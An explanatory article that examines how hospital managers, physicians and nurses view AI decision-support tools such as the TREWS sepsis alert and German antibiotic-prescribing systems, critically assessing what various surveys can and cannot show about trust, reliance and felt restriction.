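# Clinician trust and the feeling of being restricted by AI decision-support tools in hospitals

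## What the tools do, who decides about them, and what is being measured

An AI decision-support tool is software that uses a model trained on past records to give a clinician or hospital planner a prediction, alert or recommendation, while a person makes the decision. Hospitals use these tools to flag patients who may be deteriorating, suggest drugs and fluids, read images and forecast how many nurses a ward will need. Older decision-support tools used rules that programmers wrote by hand, such as "alert if the heart rate and the temperature are both above these limits".

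These tools can help only if people act on them sensibly, so researchers have asked managers, physicians and nurses whether the tools restrict them, how far they rely on the outputs and how much they need to understand. Other researchers have studied what clinicians do, using experiments and hospital records. The two sets of findings sometimes disagree, partly because the studies often measure different things under the same name.

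### From patient data to a clinician's response

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitors patients for sepsis, a whole-body inflammatory response that damages organs and can kill. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Bayesian Health sells it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked at a 285-bed community hospital, which switched it on in the emergency department in November 2017 and on the inpatient units in March 2018.

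The developers trained the model on five years of records from three hospitals. For each current patient, the software combines new measurements from the electronic health record with the patient's history to compute a risk score for sepsis. The model uses combinations of values that tend to occur with sepsis, rather than a fixed cut-off for any one measurement, and accounts for other illnesses that resemble sepsis. After clinicians at this hospital gave feedback on early versions, the developers required both a high score and a sign of organ dysfunction for an alert, so that a physician who went to the bedside would find something to confirm. Alerts came somewhat later as a result, but Henry and colleagues think the change probably helped clinicians accept the tool.

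When an alert fires, an icon appears in the record, and the clinician can open it or carry on working. The icon opens a page that lists the measurements the model uses, with a star beside the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing one value at a time with the population average and recalculating the risk. For example, lactate gets a star if replacing the patient's level with the average changes the score a lot. Nurses have their own assessment section. A physician or other prescriber can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information comes in, and can order treatment from the same page.

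Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and generated 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated, so they agreed with roughly one in three of all alerts. The 89% includes alerts that clinicians evaluated and dismissed, so it measures attention rather than agreement.

Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a competing tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The gap between the two tools has no single explanation, because they differ in training data, in exactly what they predict and in the support hospitals gave them, and because acknowledging an alert takes less effort than evaluating one.

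### The forms a tool can take

A hospital can deliver the same prediction in ways that restrict the user more or less. The least restrictive is to leave a score in the record until someone looks for it. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases*, which describes a tool for anaesthetists in San Francisco, uses "passive" for alerts that users have to find and "active" for those in plain view. An active alert may be noninterruptive, like a coloured notice at the side of the screen. If it is interruptive, the user must respond before going on with the record. The San Francisco team chose the coloured notice partly because a pop-up might appear during an emergency in surgery.

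A dismissible pop-up interrupts clinicians, but they can close it with a click. Laboratory testing specialists call an ordering alert that the clinician can override a "soft stop", as *Approaches to developing and implementing a molecular diagnostics stewardship program* explains. TREWS replaced a pop-up that used hand-written rules and fired whenever a patient met at least two criteria for systemic inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. One physician told Henry and colleagues that the old pop-up was "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test after the clinician had already ruled out sepsis.

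A default order is a choice the software fills in, which stands unless the clinician changes it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) showed 11 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta two mock alerts about intravenous fluids, one opt-in and one opt-out. Ten preferred the opt-in version. The alerts also differed in wording, so the default may not fully explain the preference.

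The most forceful of these forms is the hard stop, which blocks work until the clinician responds. Usage of the term varies somewhat, and *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* applies it both to interruptive alerts that require a click and to more restrictive stops.

The form of a recommendation can vary independently of its content. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital clinicians to receive the same recommendation, to prescribe a standard heart-failure drug, either as a pop-up at the moment of ordering or as an item in a sidebar. A clinician who complains that "the AI" restricts them may be complaining about a pop-up that would bother them just as much if a hand-written rule had produced it. Studies of rule-based alerts can therefore indicate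 how clinicians will respond to the form of an AI tool, but not how good its predictions are. Users often don't distinguish clearly between the two kinds of tool. Most of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed could not say how the logic of TREWS differed from that of the old alert.

### Who chooses and who uses

Hospital managers are the people with authority to buy a tool, introduce it or set rules for it, and some also treat patients. Their reasons for choosing a tool, such as regulatory clearance or insurance payments, can have little to do with how nurses will respond to it. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that this means the agency found it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In September Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the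 US public insurer for older people, had approved an add-on payment for the device.

Managers and users may want opposite things from the same product. CIDRAP describes a tool that can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, an obvious selling point. But the version Henry and colleagues studied held back its alerts because clinicians wanted something they could verify.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) found a similar distance at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 15 clinicians who receive pop-ups and seven people who decide on them, design them or maintain them. An information systems specialist considered an alert "really good" if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. The clinicians wanted alerts that suited the individual patient,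 and they rarely found the sepsis alerts accurate or informative. One member of a governance committee, of the kind that approves new alerts, said that colleagues pushed for pop-ups because they did not trust clinicians to do the right thing unprompted. One clinical lead knew of no way for users to give feedback on an alert except a comment box, where most comments were angry. The sample is small and self-selected (about 430 of the people invited never replied), so it cannot show how common these views are.

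It does illustrate why a manager's answer to the question "do your physicians feel restricted?" is a second-hand report. She infers the feeling from complaints, usage figures and conversations with whoever speaks up, and she may have staked money or reputation on the tool. Her answer is weak evidence of what physicians feel, but it is good evidence of what managers believe, which matters because managers act on those beliefs. A manager who also sees patients can report first-hand on her own use of the tool, but not on her colleagues' use.

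Physicians and nurses also differ in what they can decide. In TREWS, a nurse can assess a patient but cannot place the treatment orders, so a physician and a nurse who both report feeling restricted may have different freedoms in mind. Staffing planners are even further from patient care. If a model forecasts a quiet weekend and the planner cuts a shift, the ward nurses have to work with fewer staff. A survey that asked only the planner about restriction would miss the people most likely to feel it. Researchers in human-AI teaming study how to divide such work between people and software.

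### Attitudes, behaviour and actual freedom

Five terms carry most of the argument about these tools.

| Term | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to depend on a tool when a wrong output could do harm | Trust questionnaires |
| Reliance | Acting on a tool's output | Decisions in test cases; logs of real decisions |
| Perceived restriction | A user's feeling that a tool narrows their freedom to decide or act, whether or not it does | Agreement scales; interviews |
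| Professional autonomy | A clinician's freedom to decide on care by their own judgement within the rules of the profession | Inspection of what the software and the hospital's rules permit; more often, questionnaires |
| Critical understanding | Knowing enough about a tool and its limits to judge whether to follow a given output | Success in telling right outputs from wrong ones; more often, self-ratings |

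Trust and perceived restriction are attitudes, while reliance is a behaviour. Autonomy is a condition that a person can have or lack without knowing it, and critical understanding is an ability.

Researchers do not reliably distinguish trust from reliance. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 65 papers and found researchers using "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. One paper defined appropriate trust as the share of tasks in which people followed the model when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong, which is the accuracy of their decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues sort the concepts into beliefs, intentions and actions. They classify appropriate trust as a belief, and consider trust appropriate when a person's belief in the system's trustworthiness equals its actual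 trustworthiness. A belief above that level is over-trust, and one below it is under-trust.

The corresponding behaviours are overreliance, which means following a wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one. A physician may over-trust a tool for months without over-relying on it, if the tool happens to make no mistakes on her patients during that time.

Clinicians may follow a tool's advice without trusting it. In an invented example, a resident on night duty gets a sepsis alert from a tool she thinks is usually wrong. The hospital requires a written reason for every dismissal, and she will have to explain any case she misses, so she orders the antibiotics. The log records that she followed the alert, even though she has little trust in the tool.

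A senior colleague thinks the same tool is excellent but resents having to answer its alert before he can enter any other order, when he was already on his way to that patient. His trust and perceived restriction are both high, although the treatment decision remains entirely his. The physicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed also trusted their tool, TREWS, but it did not block their work and they did not feel that it disrupted their agency. Several interviewees did worry that regulators might one day use such systems to standardise care against a clinician's judgement. The interviewees were 20 people at one hospital who had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk about it, and the paper's listed affiliations include the company that sells it.

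The third clinician picks from an ordering menu after the hospital has removed a laboratory test from it. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions* calls this "restriction of choice" and found it in three of the 27 studies it reviewed. Where hospitals removed an order option, clinicians ordered fewer tests and spending fell. If a researcher asks this clinician whether the software restricts her, she may honestly answer no, so a questionnaire might well miss a restriction that a count of her orders would reveal.

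### How researchers measure them

Most surveys use agreement scales, on which respondents rate a statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Darla and colleagues used a five-point scale with 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians, and 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Three quarters would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 44% for a critically ill patient. Respondents to a general question about "trust in AI" have to imagine the patient themselves, so two surveys can get different answers because their respondents imagined different patients.

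One of the three statements in Darla and colleagues' trust scale is that understanding AI outputs increases trust. A clinician who trusts no AI tool could fully agree with that. The scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.74, a statistic that measures how closely answers to a set of items vary together, but not whether the items measure trust. Darla and colleagues state that they measured perceived acceptability, using mock alerts and hypothetical scenarios, and did not measure use.

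Self-ratings are an especially poor guide to critical understanding. Some TREWS users wrongly assumed that it checked each value against a threshold. An emergency physician told Henry and colleagues in an interview that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", meaning the cues available only at the bedside. Recognizing this limit is a form of critical understanding that requires no knowledge of the model's mathematics.

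Researchers measure reliance directly by giving clinicians test cases in which some of the tool's outputs are deliberately wrong and counting how often the clinicians follow the tool. Because the right answers are known in advance, over- and underreliance are easy to compute. The test is artificial, however, since no patient is at risk and no other patients are waiting.

Override logs record the decisions clinicians make in real work to act against an alert or recommendation. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports override rates as high as 96% for some alerts. Its explanations include alerts with no clinical relevance and alert fatigue, the tendency to overlook most warnings when there are too many. A high override rate may therefore reflect underreliance or good judgment, and someone has to review the cases to find out which.

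Many questionnaires borrow from the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. In this model, people intend more strongly to use a system when they believe it will be useful for their work and easy to use. Perceived ease of use also raises perceived usefulness, and intention leads to use. Darla and colleagues, for example, tie six of their items, covering topics such as accuracy and efficiency, to perceived usefulness.

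Ackerhans, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the role of professional identity*, argue that acceptance theories of this sort pay too little attention to hospital hierarchies and to how physicians see their profession. Their review of 131 studies found that some professionals experienced decision support as a threat to their control and autonomy, while others felt that it enhanced both. A physician could therefore rate a tool useful and easy to use and still resist it. Compulsory tools are also difficult for the model to account for, because it attributes use to intention, and a hard stop forces clinicians to respond whether or not they intended to. The hospital would still log the resident on night duty as a user even though she would score low on every item of an acceptance questionnaire.

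## Surveys of hospital managers and executives

Managers decide whether an AI tool reaches the ward, but researchers have studied their views much less often than those of clinicians. In *Decision support systems for antibiotic prescription in hospitals*, Tokgöz, Krayter and colleagues (2024) at the University of Siegen asked German hospital managers about software that recommends which antibiotic a patient should get, at what dose and for how long. Misuse of antibiotics promotes bacterial resistance, and the paper cites an estimate that as much as 30–50% of antibiotic use in hospitals is unnecessary or inappropriate.

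### The German survey of 118 managers

The Siegen team used the Federal Statistical Office's directory to find a contact for each hospital, leaving out psychiatric, geriatric and rehabilitation facilities. They emailed 1,416 contacts, who could answer the online questionnaire themselves or forward it to a responsible colleague. The survey ran from December 2022 to May 2023, with monthly reminders, and 118 people completed it, a response rate of about 8%.

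Of the 118 respondents, 72 were medical managers and 16 were nursing managers. The other 30 included people in charge of hospital pharmacies, hygiene and antibiotic stewardship programmes, which oversee how a hospital uses these drugs. The paper defines managers as people who are not personally involved in treatment, though some of the 72 medical managers may well still see patients. Only six respondents worked at a hospital that already used decision support for antibiotics. Nearly all the others were predicting how a tool would work out without having seen one used at their own hospital.

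The questionnaire followed the Human-Organization-Technology fit framework. Under this framework, the success of a hospital IT system depends on how well the users, the organisation and the software suit one another. Respondents rated most items on five-point scales. Three chief physicians and two nursing managers tried out a draft, and the team changed some wording in response, but they did not test the questionnaire's validity statistically. Germany's Federal Ministry of Health funded the work but, according to the paper, had no role in the planning or the writing.

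The table shows the answers most relevant to restriction, reliance, understanding and technical fit. Respondents said how important each of the first five items was for introducing a tool successfully, and whether they agreed with each of the last three.

| Item | Very important, or agree | Moderately important, or agree moderately |
|---|---|---|
| Training of potential users | 86% | 14% |
| Compatibility with existing technical structures | 80% | 15% |
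| Support from management | 73% | 25% |
| Participation of users in development and introduction | 42% | 43% |
| Knowledge and understanding of how AI-based systems work | 17% | 45% |
| Use could make treatment more objective and standardised | 54% | 38% |
| Use could lead to habituation and dependence | 24% | 56% |
| Trust in the way such systems work | 21% | 59% |

The published results contain no item on whether users feel restricted. Tokgöz and colleagues may still have asked about it, because for several groups of questions they report only the items that drew the most agreement, and a statement that most managers rejected could have been left out. The closest published item is on standardisation, which 92% of managers expected to some degree. Tokgöz and colleagues count standardisation as a benefit. A physician who wants to depart from the standard for a particular patient might call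 it a restriction, but the managers did not say so, and the 92% figure does not show that they expected resentment.

Eighty percent of the managers thought that using such a tool could lead to habituation and dependence, though most of them were only moderately convinced. These are two different things, and neither is the same as overreliance, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how much overreliance the managers expected. A physician who opens the tool out of habit for every infection but checks each recommendation properly is habituated to it without overrelying on it. Dependence is more worrying because it might mean that she can no longer choose a drug when the software is down.

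The item on understanding covers knowledge of how AI-based systems work, which is not the same as critical understanding. Only 17% of the managers rated this knowledge very important, while 86% rated training very important. Apparently many managers want staff who can operate the tool and are less concerned that they know how it works. The interviews with TREWS users suggest that this could be sensible, but it depends on what the training covers, which the item does not specify.

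Between 68% and 75% of the managers felt poorly or rather poorly informed about each of several aspects of these systems, including how they function, how effective they are and what the law requires. Yet 80% trusted the way such systems work. At least 48% of the managers (80 + 68 − 100) therefore trusted how the systems work despite feeling that they knew little about it. Tokgöz and colleagues rightly point out that a person can consistently think knowledge important while lacking it, but if managers trust a system without this knowledge, it is only by luck that their trust matches how good the system is.

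Technical compatibility was important to 95% of respondents, easy access to the system and its data to 99%, and a manageable interface to 96%. Few managers would probably call any of these unimportant, so the percentages mean less than they seem to. The description of the hospitals is more informative. Only 59% of respondents mentioned an electronic patient record among their digital systems, and 49% mentioned electronic ordering. A tool that takes its data from the patient record would have little data to use in a hospital without one.

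Two of the published totals do not match the sum of their components. The paper reports that 82% of managers expected better work processes, but the components are 20% and 52%, which add up to 72%. For the importance of trust it reports 99%, but the components are 95% and 7%, which add up to 102%. These are probably reporting errors, and they do not change the overall findings.

### How far 118 answers can stretch

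Even if the team had drawn the 118 managers at random, their answers would differ somewhat from those of all German hospital managers. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. For a result of 50% this is 1.96 × √(0.25/118), or about 0.09. A reported 50% is therefore compatible with a true figure anywhere from 41% to 59%. The margin is slightly smaller for results further from the middle. For the 62% who thought it important that users understand how AI works, the range is roughly 53% to 71%, so probably more than half of managers hold this view, if the sample is a fair one.

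The margin of error is much wider for subgroups. For the 16 nursing managers, it is about 25 percentage points for a result of 50%, so comparing them with the medical managers is useful only if the gap is very large. The six respondents whose hospitals already had a tool are too few for the formula to be of much use.

The larger problem is that the sample was not random. Managers chose whether to answer, and those interested in AI were presumably more willing to complete a questionnaire about it. The margin-of-error formula does not account for this. For example, 92% of respondents were open or rather open to using such a system, with a margin of about 5 points. If only 60% of the 1,298 contacts who never completed the survey were open to it, a figure chosen purely for illustration, openness among all 1,416 would be about 63%, far outside the calculated range of 87% to 97%. More reminders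 might have reduced this error, but a larger sample recruited in the same way would not, because it would only give a more precise estimate of what interested managers think.

The respondents' hospitals were spread across the German states in nearly the same way as hospitals in general, but managers who were keen on AI could still have been overrepresented.

### What German physicians and experts added

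A team with some of the same members had earlier studied what hinders or helps the introduction of AI tools for choosing antibiotics (Tokgöz, Hafner and Dockweiler, 2023, *Faktoren für die Implementierung von KI-basierten Entscheidungsunterstützungssystemen zur Antibiotikavorhersage im Krankenhaus*). They interviewed 14 hospital physicians, from junior doctors to heads of department, for about half an hour each between June and December 2021. The Federal Ministry of Health paid for this study too. The physicians did not need to have used such a tool, so they too were mostly describing expectations.

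Ten of the 14 named giving up decision-making authority or responsibility as a hindrance, the most common answer. Nine named habituation and dependence, and six named a change in their professional role towards working from a checklist. Tokgöz, Hafner and Dockweiler relate these answers to reactance, an unpleasant state in which people who feel they are losing freedom act to protect it. A physician in that state might reject a recommendation for the right drug because it seems to threaten her standing.

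The count of ten is an imprecise measure of perceived restriction, because "giving up" authority could describe either a physician whose software or employer takes the decision away from her or one who lets it go because following the tool is easier. The interviewees also worried about the second case, fearing that colleagues would adopt recommendations uncritically. Given the counts, at least five of the 14 must have raised both lost authority and dependence. If a hospital responded to the worry about lost authority by making the tool easier to ignore, it would not address the worry about dependence.

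Physicians and managers seem to have viewed standardisation differently. Most managers expected it, and the paper treats it as a benefit. Four physicians also named it as a factor in favour of such tools, but six objected that "checklist medicine" leaves out the patient's individual circumstances. The two groups agreed on technical fit, and 11 physicians wanted the tool to work with existing systems and take its data from them automatically. Seven physicians wanted to understand the reasons for a recommendation, while only two named knowledge of the technology as helpful. This distinction is useful because explaining one recommendation is a very different task for a hospital from providing a course on machine learning.

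Fourteen interviews cannot show what percentage of German physicians hold a given view. The interviewers asked open questions, so a physician who did not mention losing authority may just not have thought of it during the interview. All the participants came from one federal state, through three cooperating hospitals, and Tokgöz, Hafner and Dockweiler say they learned little about physicians who reject decision-support tools outright.

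In *Implementation of artificial intelligence-based decision support systems for antibiotic prescribing in hospitals*, Tokgöz, Albrecht and Dockweiler (2025) then tried to establish which factors experts agree on. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's anonymised results and answer again. Of 511 people invited, 77 took part in the first round and 36 in the second, most of them hospital staff with expertise in antibiotics. The panel agreed strongly that qualified people should validate a tool's results, which is closer to critical understanding than the managers' item was. It also agreed that tools should give precise recommendations with direct instructions and list an equivalent alternative. These experts therefore did not object to directive tools, provided that the clinician has a second option and a qualified person checks the tool's recommendation.

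The panel was split on whether more experienced users are more sceptical of AI tools, to a degree that can harm the tools' introduction. Half of the second-round participants agreed or rather agreed, and 47% disagreed or rather disagreed. Six of the 14 physicians in the interviews had linked scepticism to experience. Managers should probably not be too sure that resistance comes from senior doctors being set in their ways. Neither the Delphi paper nor the manager survey reports an item on whether users feel restricted.

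### American executives and the firms that survey them

The German managers answered before most of today's tools existed. Newer surveys come mainly from the United States, where commercial firms run them and publish the results in press releases, often with little detail about methods.

Sage Growth Partners surveyed 101 senior executives of US hospitals and health systems in the second quarter of 2025, according to TechTarget. Sage published the results itself. In a later release, Sage Growth Partners (2025) describes itself as a growth strategy and marketing firm for healthcare, with expertise in bringing products to market. A firm like that wins business partly by showing that it knows what hospital executives think. This gives it a reason to publish striking numbers, but no obvious reason to prefer that executives trust or distrust AI.

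In the American Hospital Association's *How Do Health Executives View AI?*, 38% of executives agreed completely or somewhat that AI algorithms are robust enough to rely on, 36% disagreed and 27% were neutral. Healthcare Dive reported that only 12% thought the algorithms robust enough, alongside the more than 80% who thought AI could improve clinical decisions. The 12% presumably counts only those who agreed completely, and the contrast is weaker when those who agreed somewhat are included. With 101 respondents, the margin of error at 50% is nearly 10 points even under random sampling, so the survey shows that executives are divided but not whether more of them trust or doubt the algorithms.

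Executives and physicians consider different risks when relying on an algorithm. In *Why many health leaders remain hesitant about AI*, published by Chief Healthcare Executive, Sage's chief executive, Dan D'Orazio, says people may feel able to control the scale of human mistakes, whereas AI can "make things bad happen faster". An executive has to worry about an error repeating across every ward, while a physician is concerned with whether a particular recommendation is wrong for her patient. She could reasonably follow that recommendation even if her chief executive has doubts about the product.

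Carta Healthcare's surveys should be treated with more caution because the company has a commercial interest in their results. Carta sells clinical data abstraction, which means extracting information about diagnoses, treatments and outcomes from patient records, largely for registries. It combines AI with human clinical experts and markets the combination as "Hybrid Intelligence". Between December 2025 and August 2026 it issued at least four releases about surveys, all of which supported this combination.

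The first was Carta Healthcare's *Healthcare Leaders Reject Autonomous AI, Favor Hybrid Intelligence for Accuracy and Trust* (2025). A market research firm, Reaction Data, conducted the survey in November 2025 among people who opted in. According to the release, 75% relied on human validation to ensure that AI outputs were trustworthy, and 62.5% named misinterpretation of data as the top risk of AI without oversight. The release gives no sample size, but it may have been eight, because all five published percentages (62.5, 12.5, 75, 75 and 50) are whole eighths. A sample of eight would always produce this pattern, while a sample of sixteen would produce it only if all five counts were even, and larger samples would be even less likely to produce it. If there were eight respondents, "75% of respondents" means six people, and a standard 95% interval around that figure runs from about 35% to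 97%. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, reported the percentages as the results of a national survey, without a sample size.

A second release, in March 2026, covered healthcare professionals in general rather than executives. Carta Healthcare (2026) reported that 97% of them wanted AI to support clinical expertise and not replace it. The near-unanimity is unsurprising because the alternative was replacement. A physician who finds sepsis alerts intolerable and one who welcomes them could both give the majority answer.

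Carta Healthcare published *92% of Healthcare Leaders Won't Trust AI at Scale* in July 2026. The 92% is the share of respondents who said that deep healthcare expertise is critical when they evaluate an AI vendor, and the question did not require them to say what they would or would not trust. The release again omits the sample size, but the shares for who owns AI strategy (41% clinical leadership, 19% the executive team, 15% IT and 26% nobody clearly) exactly fit 27 respondents or a multiple of 27. With 27 respondents, the margin of error for a 50% result would be about 19 percentage points.

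The August release reported on members of a professional association for hospital IT executives. Carta Healthcare's *81% of Health System IT Leaders Say Clinicians Must Stay in Control* (2026) has a similar gap between title and question. The title refers to control, but 81% rated clinician involvement in designing and deploying AI as mostly or vitally important. Involvement is quite different from control, since a hospital could satisfy all of the 81% by putting two physicians on the design committee and then introduce a hard stop that leaves every other physician with less freedom than before. Pennic's *Carta Healthcare Survey* (2026) nevertheless repeated the wording about control for the trade press and added that the findings support Carta's model.

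The executives' preference for human oversight may still be real, since the German experts, who had nothing to sell, wanted the same thing. But the Carta releases add very little evidence of that preference and none about whether clinicians feel restricted, which their published figures don't measure.

### From what managers expect to what clinicians feel

If a future survey did ask managers about restriction and most predicted that their staff would feel restricted, the strength of this as evidence about the staff would depend on whether managers whose staff do feel restricted answer differently from managers whose staff do not.

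The value of a manager's report that staff feel restricted depends on how often managers say this when it is false. Suppose, hypothetically, that staff feel restricted at half of all hospitals, and that managers at 80% of those hospitals say so. If managers at 70% of the other hospitals also say so, because they have heard that doctors resent computers, a manager's report raises the probability that her staff feel restricted from 50% to just 53% (0.40 divided by 0.40 + 0.35). If managers at only 20% of the other hospitals say so, the same report raises it to 80%. Researchers cannot determine which case applies from the share of managers who report restriction. They would have to question managers and staff at the same hospitals and compare the answers, which none of the surveys here did.

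The German managers may have been closer to the first scenario, because almost none of their hospitals had an antibiotic tool for staff to complain about, and most of the managers felt poorly informed about how such tools fit into daily work. The physician interviews make a worry about lost authority plausible, but they do so regardless of what managers believe, and they concern tools that most hospitals had not yet introduced.

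Managers might equally underestimate the problem. In Carta's July survey, 44% of respondents named integration with the electronic record as slowing adoption, and only 26% named clinician trust. If the sample was as small as it appears, the 26% represents about seven people, but one would expect this ordering from respondents who hear about every failed software connection and only occasionally about a physician's irritation.

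Managers are much more reliable sources on their own plans and on facts about their institutions. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a survey of executives at 120 US health systems by Eliciting Insights, a market research firm. It found that 75% of the systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Executives would normally know whether their system uses AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *57% of health systems rank AI as top tech priority* reports Sage's finding that 41% of executives expected smaller capital budgets over the next two years, which is useful for forecasting what hospitals will buy. The article covers a Sage report from March 2026, but the sample of 101 and the 57% figure are the same as in the 2025 results, so the report most likely draws on the same answers and should not count as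 further confirmation.

Budgets are a better guide to purchases than stated enthusiasm. In Germany, 92% of the managers were open to an antibiotic tool, but 5% had one. Three years after that survey closed, Tokgöz's doctoral thesis, *KI-basierte Entscheidungsunterstützungssysteme für die Antibiotikatherapie im Krankenhaus* (2026), still described German hospitals as making little use of AI decision support, partly because it is complex to introduce. In the Sage survey, 67% of executives said their organisation was investing in AI to improve patient care, but only 10% said it was pursuing AI aggressively.

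The German answers may be most useful for predicting what a hospital would require of a tool it bought and what rules it would set. Managers who rate compatibility very important and user understanding only moderately important will probably reject a product that cannot read the hospital's records more readily than one that doesn't explain its recommendations. They are also likely to pay for training. They may be less insistent on consulting users beforehand, since 42% of managers rated user participation very important, compared with 73% for support from management. When asked about problems with antibiotic prescribing, 48% of the managers put prescribers' lack of expertise first. Managers who hold this view have a reason to want a tool that steers prescribers fairly firmly. In a free-text box, a few respondents also asked for features that would do this, such as lists of antibiotics that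 the tool explicitly advises against and recommendations that reflect the hospital's own standards.

*KI-basierte Entscheidungsunterstützungssysteme für die Antibiotikavorhersage im Krankenhaus* is a guide for hospital leaders and developers from KINBIOTICS, a project that the Federal Ministry of Health funded to develop an antibiotic tool. It recommends easing users' worries about losing influence and control, for example by letting them try the system with support before the hospital introduces it. It also recommends letting users intervene when the system makes automatic adjustments, with a login that regulates this ability according to their expertise and status. A hospital that followed both recommendations might therefore reassure junior doctors about their influence over the system while giving them less of it than their heads of department.

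## Surveys of physicians and nurses

A few researchers have asked clinicians directly whether they feel restricted, which cannot be learned from the managers' answers. In an early example, *Intention to adopt clinical decision support systems in a developing country*, Sambasivan, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2012) surveyed physicians at 12 hospitals in Kuala Lumpur in the second half of 2010. They picked 450 physicians at random, in proportion to the size of each hospital and specialty, and received 309 usable questionnaires (69%). Self-selection is therefore a much smaller worry than in the German manager survey, where about 8% answered.

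### Autonomy and the intention to use a tool

Sambasivan and colleagues measured "perceived threat to professional autonomy", meaning how much a physician believes that using a system reduces her control over her work. This is close to perceived restriction, but most of the physicians were predicting the effect of using a system. They rated their agreement with six statements about this threat on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.15, just above the midpoint of 3. Other statements covered how useful and easy to use they expected such a system to be, how much their hospital involved them in decisions about it, and whether they intended to use it.

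The team analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, which has two steps. The first checks whether the answers to statements on one topic vary together, and do so more closely than they vary with answers on other topics. The team dropped two statements from each set at this stage to improve the fit, which left four on autonomy. The second step estimates how strongly each attitude goes with the intention to use the system when the other attitudes stay the same. The result was roughly

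intention = −0.40 × threat + 0.24 × involvement + 0.40 × expected usefulness + an unexplained part,

with every variable in standard deviations. Take two physicians who expect the system to be equally useful and feel equally involved, but who differ by one standard deviation in perceived threat. The model predicts that the more threatened one will score 0.40 standard deviations lower on intention, which is about a third of a point on the five-point scale. The three attitudes together accounted for 47% of the variation in intention.

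Perceived threat therefore mattered about as much as expected usefulness, and the two were only weakly correlated (no stronger than −0.2). A physician could expect a system to improve her work and still feel threatened by it. This supports the criticism by Ackerhans and colleagues that acceptance theories built on usefulness are incomplete.

Hospitals often consult physicians in the hope of easing their fear of losing control. In Kuala Lumpur, physicians who felt more involved were keener to use the system but felt only slightly less threatened by it (this correlation was also weak, at about −0.13).

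About 90% of the respondents had little or no experience with decision support, so the study relates one expectation to another. It also can't establish that the threat lowers the intention, because a physician who has already decided against the software may agree with any criticism of it. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, German researchers instead tried out an interview guide on seven hospital physicians who had all used the KINBIOTICS antibiotic tool. The researchers regard this first-hand experience as a key advantage over asking people to imagine a system.

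### Why nurses may answer differently

A recent survey of nurses seems to suggest the opposite. For *Barriers and facilitators for intensive care nurses in using clinical decision support*, Peyravi Latif, Degl'Innocenti and colleagues (2026) wrote to all 296 intensive care nurses at a Swedish university hospital in 2023, and 126 answered. The researchers report that these nurses did not see decision support as affecting their autonomy.

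The system is a website where nurses can look up whether two drugs can safely run through the same intravenous line. Pharmacists write the entries, so it uses no trained model. It never interrupts nurses, and they open it when they want to, so it would be surprising if many felt restricted by it.

The researchers also decided in advance to call something a barrier only if at least 60% of respondents endorsed it, which is a high threshold. About 31% of the nurses said they lacked the time to use decision support and 31% said they lacked the technology, but neither counted as a barrier. The finding that autonomy was "no barrier" could therefore mean that almost no nurses felt restricted or that a sizeable minority did.

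The survey is more informative about the gap between approving of a tool and using it. Of the nurses who answered the question, 89% said they used the website. But in answer to an open question about which sources they consulted before giving drugs together, only 39% named it, while 71% named the standard Swedish medicines reference, which generally has no compatibility data. Two thirds of respondents had at some point given intravenous drugs together without knowing whether they were compatible. Peyravi Latif and colleagues point out that nobody has published compatibility data for many combinations, so the website could not always have helped.

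Comparing the Kuala Lumpur and Swedish surveys is not a fair test of whether physicians and nurses differ, because the surveys involved different tools, respondents with different experience and different ways of scoring the answers.

The review by Ackerhans and colleagues gives a reason to expect physicians and nurses to differ. In the studies it covered, a number of physicians saw decision support as a threat to their control, while nurses more often gained authority from it. A nurse can use the tool's treatment advice to support a recommendation to the physician, and at some hospitals she can act on it herself. She can also use it to check a junior physician's orders, and some of the studies describe disputes over this. If autonomy depends partly on who may overrule whom, a tool can reduce physicians' autonomy while increasing nurses'.

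Some junior physicians felt more autonomous with a tool because they depended less on their seniors, while some senior physicians disliked it because it competed with their own instructions. In one study, junior physicians mostly accepted the tool's antibiotic recommendations but had to override them when a senior colleague preferred a different drug. A hospital that counted those overrides might mistake them for distrust of the software.

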